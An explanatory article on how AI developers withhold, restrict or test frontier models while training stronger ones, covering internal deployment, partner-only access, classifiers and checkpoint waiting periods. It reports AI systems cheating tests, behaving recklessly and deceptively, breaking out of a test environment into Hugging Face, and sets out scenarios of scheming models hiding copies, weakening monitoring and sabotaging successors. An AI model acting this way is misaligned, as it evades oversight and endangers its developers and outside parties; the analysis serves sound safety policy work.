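# Withholding the release and autonomy of AI models while training stronger ones

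## What is withheld and what continues

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability any developer has reached. Only a few companies train such models, including Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Instead of selling a model it has trained, a company can keep it for its own staff, give a few chosen partners access or leave it unused, while training a stronger one.

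Developers have long done some of this, since they keep a new model inside the company for a time before releasing it to customers. By late 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing over how far to take it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and disagreement over whether the companies should keep future frontier models internal or stop training them. These accounts are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills on the record that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

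### From training to release

A modern AI model is a network of simple computing units joined by connections of differing strength. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, explains that during training, software adjusts those strengths whenever the network makes mistakes. These strengths, called the model's weights, make up a very large file of numbers. Although building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, copying the file costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

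Pretraining, the long first stage of training, gives the model most of its general knowledge from huge amounts of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Throughout training, developers save and test checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one point in training. They also keep a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, so that researchers can measure what the model is capable of. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes both practices. Several versions of a model can therefore exist before anyone outside the company hears of it, some with fewer safeguards than any version released to the public.

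The next stage is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, defines as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Staff test the model and also use it for real work, such as writing code or running experiments. The developer may release it to the public or to chosen partners weeks or months later, or not at all. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before launching it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, think the interval has since shortened, and cite three weeks of outside testing for GPT-5. But three weeks is only how long one outside evaluator had access, so the full interval may have been much longer.

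Much internal work now goes to agents, which are models that can carry out many steps with tools, such as running code, under little supervision. An agent's autonomy is how much it may do without a person's approval. Autonomy is more worrying if the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Stix and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as when a model earns points for passing a test and learns to cheat on it. Or a model may behave well throughout training and then act differently in situations its training did not cover.

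### Release, access and autonomy

A developer that wants to hold a model back makes separate choices about release, access and autonomy. Release determines who outside the company may use the model, access determines which staff and partners may use it, and autonomy is what the model may do without someone's approval.

Stix and colleagues distinguish a model open to the whole company, perhaps including contractors, from one open only to selected teams or to a handful of people such as the chief executive and the board. Giving fewer people access reduces the number who could misuse the model, but also the number who could notice misuse. Other AI systems can also use the model, as when one agent hands work to another, and a rule about staff does not cover them.

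Models can be given different degrees of autonomy. At the lowest, an employee asks a model questions. At a higher level, the model does part of a job and a person decides what to do with the output. At the highest, the model runs a project and makes the decisions itself. Autonomy depends as much on the model's permissions as on its task. If a model can only read the company's code and suggest changes, an engineer still decides whether to merge them into the shared code. Stix and colleagues expect pressure to let models merge changes themselves, because models may come to write code faster than people can review it.

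The table sets five common kinds of restraint against these choices. Its last column records whether there are any weights to steal or misuse.

| Restraint | Release: who outside may use it | Access: which staff and partners may | Autonomy: what it may do without approval | Do the weights exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone who accepts the terms | Staff and partners, often with fewer safeguards than the public gets | The developer decides for its own agents; customers decide much of it for theirs | Yes |
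| Partner-only access | Named organisations, often for agreed purposes | Staff and those partners | The developer decides inside; terms of use limit partners | Yes |
| Internal-only use | Nobody | Anything from the whole company to a few leaders | Anything from answering questions to running projects | Yes |
| Storage without use | Nobody | Nobody runs it, though some staff can reach the files | Nothing | Yes |
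| Not training | Nobody | There is no new model to use | Nothing, though older models carry on | No |

In practice, developers mix these. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and also had Mythos 5, a version of the same model without the strict filters on biology and cybersecurity. Two months earlier, it had given only partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, although staff were using it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Outsiders could not tell how much autonomy Model 2 had from the fact that it was withheld.

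A recent example partly fits the bottom row of the table. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI development should slow down but that halting it was infeasible and undesirable. He announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the quality of the model's alignment. This is a postponement, so the row applies only until January. In September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing to selected partners first, slowing some releases and pausing some training, but that neither was stopping. Storage without use is the hardest of the five for an outsider to confirm, because an idle file produces nothing to observe.

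### Why safety policy began with release

Early safety policies at AI companies mostly dealt with whether a model was safe enough to release. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a research group that tests frontier models, traced this focus to the way ordinary products are tested. Carmakers run crash tests, toy makers look for choking hazards and drug companies run clinical trials before the product reaches the people it might hurt. The approach suits AI if most of the harm comes from malicious customers or from very wide adoption. METR said that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies followed this pattern, as did its own earlier work.

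Policymakers had other reasons to focus on release. A developer that publishes a model's weights can never recall them, so that decision deserves special care. Release also lets the public see a model's problems. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often fix problems once they are publicly visible, and that internal deployment doesn't provide this visibility.

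Delaney and colleagues point out that at the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The qualifier left a lot to each company's discretion. Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still described risk evaluation results as informing decisions about release.

### Danger before release

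METR objected in January 2025 that a powerful model is unlike a car or a toy, because just possessing it or using it privately can endanger people unconnected to the company. It gave three ways this could happen.

Theft is one risk that continues while a model is withheld. A criminal group or foreign state that steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The developer's training secrets are also worth stealing. Testing before release may reveal how dangerous the model is, but it does not protect the weights from theft. Withholding may help a little, since Delaney and colleagues judge that a model used only internally is probably no easier to steal than one offered to the public, and possibly harder.

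Another risk is that people at the developer misuse the model themselves, for ideological or practical reasons. They may have access to the helpful-only version, and a test run after they have started using the model comes too late to stop them. METR added that society probably does not want a few individuals deciding in secret how to use such systems.

The model itself may also do harm. METR feared that misaligned agents could sabotage AI research, copy their weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping them, and that some of this could begin during training. Acharya and Delaney's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* names the main possibilities. A rogue deployment is a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, self-exfiltration is a model copying itself out of the company, and successor sabotage is a model corrupting the development of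 later ones. A model inside the company is well placed to do all three because it may work on the training systems, the safety tests and the security controls. Most of this was prediction in early 2025, but by November 2026 Mills could report that unreleased models had caused security incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

Society requires strong security from people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology long before anyone deploys the results, and METR wanted the same for models that could automate AI research or build advanced bioweapons. Such rules have precedent. Stix and colleagues found that US regulators oversee the possession and use of certain biological agents before any sale, and that a company test-marketing a new chemical must keep to the quantity and number of people exposed that it has declared.

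How well the comparison fits depends on what the developer does with the model. A pathogen can escape by accident, and the worry about an agent working on a company's systems is roughly the same. Stored weights do nothing until somebody runs them, so they are more like nuclear material in a vault, where the main concern is theft. METR still regarded testing before release as probably necessary, but it also asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, to secure the weights they had before developing more powerful models, and to publish their policies for managing both.

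Three months later Stix and colleagues described two ways in which ungoverned internal use might end in disaster. In the first, loss of control, a company puts a model to work on AI research without realising that it is scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned aims. Because the model produces good results, the company gives it more computing power and freedom. The model uses them to hide copies of itself, weaken the monitoring and shape its successors, until the staff can no longer regain control. In the second, an undetected concentration of power, an executive and a few trusted researchers use an obedient model that nobody else can match to gain economic or political power, in the extreme case by seizing control of a government. Outsiders might get no warning, because progress from better software does not require conspicuous new data centres. Better alignment would help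 only with the first scenario, and confining access to a small circle could even make the second easier to carry out.

Both scenarios depend on models speeding up the research that produces their successors, which Stix and colleagues illustrate with a rough calculation. They suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third every year, so that after *t* years efficiency has grown by a factor of 3^*t*. If a model working on the research raises the yearly factor from three to nine, growth becomes 9^*t*. Nine to the power of one half is three, so a year's progress now takes six months. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but on an exponential curve it is a doubling. Tripling the rate would give 27^*t* and fit a year's progress into four months, so their example is more cautious than their wording. The calculation assumes that a model could deliver such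 a speed-up and sustain it.

The evidence is stronger for the loss-of-control scenario than for the power scenario. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities to bring about a loss of control. That judgement is now dated. Nine months later, Mills's sources described internal models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. That is far short of losing control of a model in the world, but the risk is no longer purely hypothetical. The sources also feared that their bosses would put profit ahead of safety, a much milder complaint than anything in the power scenario. But that scenario involves secrecy, so the lack of public evidence for it is only weakly reassuring.

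In a footnote, METR suggested sorting such dangers by what would stop them. Withdrawing a model from the market stops outside customers from misusing it, and ending internal use stops the harm from that use. Neither removes the risk of theft, which lasts as long as the weights exist without strong security. For a developer that withholds its best model from the public, uses it for research and trains a stronger one, the practical question is how much of the danger depends on the model being released, how much on its being used, and how much on its existing at all.

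## Choosing what to withhold and from whom

Much of the case for withholding a model concerns the people who would use it. Some would use it to attack others. Rivals can copy some of its ability by distillation, collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. Rare mistakes also happen more often when a model is used more, even for ordinary work. Suppose an agent does something destructive once in 100,000 tasks. It will cause about ten accidents a day if customers give it a million tasks daily, but only one every hundred days if staff give it a thousand daily.

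How far a restriction reduces these dangers depends on who still has access, and to what.

### General release with safeguards

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only its smallest version, with 124 million weights. It feared that people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, to mass-produce false or abusive text. It published larger versions in May and August and let selected research partners study the full model. It released that model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The restriction had already become less useful, because two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy of the full-sized model in August. *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, an April 2026 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, concludes that the fear of disruption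 proved overblown.

OpenAI could not have withdrawn any of those versions, because it had published the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI now run their leading models on computers they control or rent, and customers send in requests. That lets the companies filter the requests and withdraw a model if something goes wrong.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, depends on such filters. They are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. Anthropic explained at the launch that when a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

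Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic aimed to make any remaining universal jailbreaks so slow and difficult to use that it could catch them before they spread, but it did not promise that none existed.

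Somebody apparently got round the safeguards soon after release. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, which had found the cautious roll-out justified, saw this as the basic problem with releasing such a model publicly. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and the less filtered Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that both returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic could withdraw and repair the models because it ran them centrally. But the figure covers only one known technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

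General release brings in the most revenue and reaches the most people, though the filters reduce the benefit. Anthropic tuned them to be cautious and sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older model, even though it reported that Mythos 5 had made parts of its own drug design work about ten times faster. Customers complained about the refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reported that on 1 September the company released updated models with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity. It is unclear from these percentages whether the classifiers make fewer mistakes or let more through.

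### Vetted partners only

Fable 5 followed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic never released to the public. Anthropic says it first used Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, after reviewing the model's alignment. On 7 April, the company announced that it would give access to only about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Apple. The programme, Project Glasswing, included $100 million in usage credits and was intended to let these organisations find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had models of similar ability.

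Anthropic based the decision largely on the model's ability to find software flaws and write exploits, which are working methods of attacking a system through them. In tests on the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, Mythos Preview produced an exploit 72% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Mythos Preview also found a way to crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. People had missed the underlying flaw for 27 years, and the 1,000 runs that found it and several others cost $20,000. In nearly a dozen cases, the model combined two to four flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into a single exploit.

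Understanding AI notes that the Firefox test covered only one of the browser's layers of defence, and that most of the successes relied on two bugs that Firefox's developers have since fixed. The age of the OpenBSD flaw is not strong evidence either, because new kinds of testing tools tend to find things that older ones missed. The jump in working exploits is harder to discount. Skilled attackers used to be scarce and expensive, which protected many systems that were never very secure.

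The timing of a release also mattered because 99% of the thousands of flaws the model had found were still unrepaired at the announcement. A general release would have let attackers search for them while maintainers were still repairing them. RTÉ's *Fail Safe* considered whether the warning was hype and concluded that it had substance. Some partners were already getting better results than with earlier tools, and the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called in the heads of the big banks to warn them.

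Limiting access to partners keeps out most attackers and greatly reduces the number of accidents. Partners can still have accidents, and Anthropic urged them not to use the model where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse. Copying also remains possible, because Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic and a contract restricting them to cybersecurity work is weaker protection than denying them access. The limit hampers defence mainly for organisations outside the programme, which benefit when a partner repairs software they use but cannot use the model on their own systems.

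The restriction also suited Anthropic commercially. The model was expensive to run, and at $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that models process) it cost partners five times as much as Opus 4.6. Anthropic was already short of computing power. Its annualised revenue had risen from $14 billion in mid-February to $30 billion in early April, and it had cut usage limits at busy hours. Anthropic could hardly have served everyone, so it gave up less revenue by withholding the model than the model's abilities suggest. Keeping the model from rivals also helped protect a lead. This does not show that the fear of misuse was insincere, but outsiders cannot tell how long Anthropic would have held back if the model had been cheap to run.

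In its safety policy, Anthropic says that if no other company has released a model with significant capabilities, it will delay releasing its own until it has a strong argument for going ahead or has lost its lead. A rival's release could therefore end the delay without any improvement in the safeguards.

Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, at less than half the price, and said better safeguards had made the release possible. It now restricted the model's most dangerous abilities rather than the whole model. Glasswing members could upgrade to Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity filters lifted, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Mythos 5.1 was still limited to vetted partners.

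OpenAI made a similar division that summer. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it tested stronger protections.

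In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), the company concluded that the model was its first to meet the threshold. In one test, built from 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, Astra found and used two more that nobody had reported. In another, it created an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and, later, defenders admitted through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The model would refuse such work for everyone else. In a set of jailbreak tests, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve got past its refusals, and stopping those would have depended on the classifiers and monitoring around the model. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes slow or stop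 legitimate work, including defensive security work and long agent tasks not obviously related to hacking. The hold on public release ended, and by December a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the company's strongest public model.

### Finished products without access to the model

A stricter developer could let only its own staff use the model and offer outsiders just the results of its work, such as a repaired program or a candidate drug. No leading company has made this its general policy, but there are partial examples. People who run OpenBSD are safer now that its maintainers have fixed the 27-year-old flaw, though hardly any of them have used Mythos Preview. Anthropic's scientists have used Mythos 5 to design proteins, and 9 of their 14 targets yielded strong drug candidates. The company could sell those candidates to a drug maker without selling access to the model.

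Under this arrangement, an attacker cannot ask for an exploit. Rivals see a finished result and learn little about the steps that produced it, so distillation becomes much harder. Some information still gets out. OpenAI showed users only summaries of the reasoning of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, yet competitors copied the key ideas within months. They could use o1 itself, so a product that takes no requests would reveal less, but rivals would still learn from a striking result that something is possible and worth pursuing.

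The protection depends on how narrow the product is. A chatbot or coding assistant that takes free-form instructions gives much the same access as the bare model, while a drug candidate gives almost none. The developer's staff also have to check each product before handing it over, because a customer may be unable to tell that the model made a mistake in a finished program or inserted something harmful. All the opportunity for misuse now lies with the people who run the model.

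Offering finished products instead of access to the model would have large drawbacks. Stripe, a payments company, reported that Fable 5 took one day to make a change throughout a codebase of 50 million lines, a job that would have taken a whole team more than two months. To do this work itself, Anthropic would need each customer's private code and enough engineers to manage every job. It would sell less and probably miss uses that only customers would think of. It might also compete with its customers, for instance in drug discovery. Defence would be slower too, because dozens of organisations searching their own software can repair more than one company's staff working on their behalf.

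### Internal use only

If a company keeps a model entirely in-house, customers can't misuse it, outsiders can't use its answers to copy it, and the public can't have accidents with it. The remaining dangers come from theft, the staff and the model itself.

Anthropic's Model 2, which the company's staff were using heavily in the summer of 2026, is the clearest current example, although Anthropic does not describe withholding it as a safety measure. The company told Axios that Model 2 is one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and never intends to release. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that Anthropic could be withholding it because it is specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors catch up.

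The published figures suggest that Model 2's advantage over Mythos 5 is specialised. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on an index of general ability, roughly a month's progress, but scored 62.8% against 50.3% on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. A small lead on an index may therefore understate the difference. Anthropic has not announced an end to the restriction.

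"Internal" access can also include many people. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported, from the company's own disclosure, that Anthropic did not run the filters that block help with biological weapons on 133 million conversations between its contractors and its models from May 2025 to April 2026. The public versions had those filters throughout, so contractors faced fewer barriers to getting such help than ordinary customers did.

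A company that releases nothing gives up direct sales, which can be expensive at the wrong time. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, partly because it did not want to start a race. He thought the delay had real commercial consequences. Withholding a model also keeps hospitals, scientists and software maintainers from using it, and gives the public less chance to find out what AI can do.

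Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, went furthest with this strategy, and that last drawback has troubled him. He co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 to build an AI far more capable than people, and said that this AI would be the company's first release. The plan frees the company from the pressure to ship something every few months, but it also means that nobody outside tests the technology until it is at its most powerful.

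In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually. Engineers made aircraft and operating systems safer by putting them into use and correcting the failures, and he saw no reason for AI to be different. He also thought that people cannot properly imagine very powerful AI until they see it, and that governments and companies would take the danger more seriously once they had. His company, which had not yet released a product, still planned by default to go straight to superintelligence, but he said it might change course if the work took long enough or if having powerful AI in use proved very valuable. Even under the original plan, he said, the final release would come in stages.

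His argument works best for failures that are visible and survivable. Releasing a model helps expose problems like bad medical advice or deleted files. It is a poor way to find out whether the model can help somebody make a pathogen, since the first clear evidence might be an outbreak.

Anthropic's latest restriction covers models it had meant to sell. Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which fell short of what more capable models require. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage at length. Several news reports conflated this pause with the six-week delay in pretraining, which concerns a model that does not exist yet. The release pause applies to models further along in development. It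 has delayed some launches, has no end date, and was still in force in early December.

Ending a pause when the safeguards are ready makes more sense than setting its length in advance. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar point about OpenAI's slowdown in August, arguing that companies should give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable standard. The weakness is that Anthropic sets the standard for its own classifiers, decides when they meet it, and loses sales until they do.

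Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% when the market opened after the company announced the pause, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Rumours that the company had made a breakthrough against encryption were also circulating, so the rise is weak evidence that markets reward caution, but it suggests that a company can announce a pause without an immediate penalty.

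### Internal use during a restriction

In all the recent cases, the developer delayed or refused release while its staff kept using or training the model. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview describes heavy internal use for coding and generating data. It rates the overall risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic thus reduced the danger from customers' use while accepting more danger from its own, and gained whatever speed the model added to its research.

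OpenAI restricted more of its internal work than Anthropic had in April. It paused activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security rules. Its report *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. Some Astra training and testing continued under the stricter rules, and safety work had priority to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, before releasing Astra to anyone. Anthropic later took a similar step with a model it did not name. Amodei wrote that the company had delayed the model's full internal deployment and limited its use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

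In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased model, which OpenAI has not named, played a key part. OpenAI has since deactivated it, according to Fortune (2026). Withholding the model from customers did not protect Hugging Face, because the breach happened during OpenAI's own testing. Deactivation stops the model from doing the same again, but does not necessarily mean OpenAI has deleted the weights.

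## Testing a model before its own developer uses it

Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it in April 2026. A safety test timed for the announcement could have protected the partners about to receive the model, but it would have come too late for Anthropic's own systems, where the model was already writing code and generating data.

The blog post *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. METR wants better forecasts of a model's capabilities before training even begins.

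### What the test has to cover

A test before internal use should establish what the model can do, whether it shows signs of misalignment, and whether the company's security is ready for it.

To measure dangerous capabilities, testers check whether the model could do the work of AI researchers, break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon. They test the helpful-only version and need to give it good tools and plenty of computing time, because staff will give the model both once they have access.

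Misalignment is harder to test for. Testers can give the model chances to cheat, deceive or exceed its permissions, then examine its actions and reasoning. Bad behaviour is strong evidence of a problem, but good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety because the model may act differently in other situations.

Security has to be ready before the other tests start, because testing a model means running it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model, and has added barriers so that a single break-in is not enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. Anthropic has also hardened its training and testing environments, and has set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. But a company can only learn how much security it needs from the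 capability tests, which come later. The cautious solution is to assume that a new model is considerably more capable than the last one until the tests show otherwise.

### What the companies require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets no test that every model must pass before staff use it. Its rules on internal models mostly concern what Anthropic must publish about them. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report on its public models and some internal ones. It includes internal models that it judges could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. It always includes any model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

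Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of making that judgement. Staff may use the model throughout, and the deadline moves back if Anthropic takes longer to make the judgement. The next risk report must discuss whether the decision to deploy the model internally still seems reasonable. This review may improve later decisions, but it cannot prevent harm from the first one.

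OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has stricter rules for the most dangerous models. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical capability if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI must secure a High model during development and put safeguards in place before deploying it. A Critical model also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Astra has made this rule relevant in practice. In August OpenAI began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and said it would revise the framework to cover training and deployment together.

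Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, requires a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new frontier model's first external deployment. The company requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against insiders. If a model reaches the thresholds for AI research or misalignment, an internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before any "high-risk internal deployment", though not before further training. The scope of this requirement depends largely on which uses the company considers high-risk. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes parts of the update but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

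The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked companies what safety testing they required before broad internal deployment. OpenAI cited its rule for Critical models and said it had no such models, which was true until Astra. Another company reported no formal requirements, and a third said it put the same effort into managing the risks of internal and external deployments.

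The companies also gave different answers about when outside testers finished testing. One said before broad internal deployment, and another said after. A third said the outside tests for scheming, hacking and the model's awareness of its situation were finished beforehand, but not all the other outside tests were. Two said they restricted staff access to helpful-only models, and one said it logged all internal use for at least 30 days. Because the companies were describing their own practices, their answers are better evidence of how much the rules vary than of how well the companies follow them.

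### The one-day review of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's practice has gone beyond its written policy. Before making Mythos Preview widely available to staff as an agent, the company introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment. According to *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card, specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about 12 assessments in parallel. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and the company began using the model internally.

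The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, while Anthropic was monitoring its internal use of the model. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that the company had worried about long tasks on networked systems but found them hard to test in advance. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic called the final model "greatly improved", but acknowledged that some reckless and deceptive behaviour remained. The partners therefore received a better-behaved model than the one Anthropic had first used internally.

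A day is very little time for such a review. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which recommends at least 20 business days for most such evaluations. A 24-hour review might still catch a model that misbehaves often and openly, but even a longer one might have missed these problems if its tests did not resemble the work that later revealed them. Anthropic plans to repeat and improve the process.

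*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience at OpenAI that summer. The company gave some staff a model trained to work on tasks for long periods, and the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. The limited trial served as a further stage of testing and exposed fewer people and systems than a company-wide launch would have.

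### Registering a checkpoint and waiting

A developer could guarantee testers some time with a new model before anyone put it to work. It would first file a digital fingerprint of the checkpoint, a short string of characters calculated from the file, with an outside auditor. The same file always produces the same string, and changing even one weight produces a different one, so the auditor can confirm which checkpoint the developer registered and when. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the string, so the auditor doesn't hold a copy of the model that someone might steal.

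For a set number of days, the developer would then use the checkpoint only for safety testing. Staff could not have it write the company's code, produce training data or run research experiments. The fingerprint would not show whether staff complied, so the auditor would need reliable records of which checkpoints the company ran and what it used them for.

The procedure would also need rules for emergencies and for related checkpoints. An extra hour of training changes the fingerprint as completely as building a new model would, so somebody has to decide which changes are large enough to require a new wait.

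Suppose the wait is 14 days and a developer saves three checkpoints in March 2027. Checkpoint A is the first complete version of a model. B is A after another week of training, and C is a copy of A with a fix for a fault the testers found. The table shows when staff could start using each one, depending on whether it gets its own wait or shares A's.

| Checkpoint | Date filed | First day of use with its own wait | First day of use if it shares A's wait | Days of testing if it shares A's wait |
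|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 March | 15 March | 15 March | 14 |
| B | 8 March | 22 March | 15 March | 7 |
| C | 12 March | 26 March | 15 March | 3 |

B should have its own wait, since the extra training may have given it new abilities. Otherwise a developer could register a weak checkpoint early and keep training it during the wait. A full wait for C would let staff use the faulty A from 15 March but not the corrected version until 26 March. It would be better to withdraw A and give C a shorter wait, long enough to confirm that the correction works and has not changed anything else. The auditor should probably decide which changes qualify for the shorter wait, because a developer in a hurry could describe almost any change as a correction.

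Suppose that on 10 March attackers start exploiting a flaw in widely used software, and A is the only model able to repair it. An emergency rule might allow a few named people to use A for that repair, with immediate notice to the auditor. The wait would continue for all other uses. Without such limits, the developer could start to treat competition from a rival as an emergency.

Amodei has announced that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. This is looser than a wait reserved for safety testing, which would rule out all other work with the model. How much such waits slow AI progress is a separate question from how much testing they allow.

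### Fixed waits and evidence

A fixed wait is easy to check, because an auditor who can see the records only has to compare dates and need not settle arguments about test results. The company also cannot shorten the wait in response to a rival's launch. But the wait ends on the same day whatever the tests find. If testers discovered on 13 March that A was trying to evade monitoring, a rule based only on time would still allow staff to use it two days later.

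A gate based on evidence would keep A out of use until the developer had dealt with the problem, and it could clear a harmless model quickly. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board must also approve if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the risk. These people know far more about the model than an outsider does, but the company they run benefits from using it.

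A minimum wait and a requirement for evidence can support each other, since the wait gives testers time that managers cannot take away, and the requirement stops a model from going into use merely because the time is up. Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run combines the two. It lasts at least six weeks, and Johnson reports that Amodei may extend it if he is unsatisfied with progress on safety and security by January. Outsiders can confirm that six weeks have passed, but they cannot easily judge whether Amodei should be satisfied. The arrangement would be stronger if the company published its standard in advance and an independent reviewer decided whether the company had met it.

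### When tests stop measuring

Any such gate depends on tests that can distinguish a more dangerous model from a less dangerous one, and many capability tests are becoming less able to do this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on reproducing research results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and 15 months later they scored too close to the maximum for the benchmark to measure further improvement. METR found that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure. A model able to work for a week and one able to work for a month might get similar scores on such a test.

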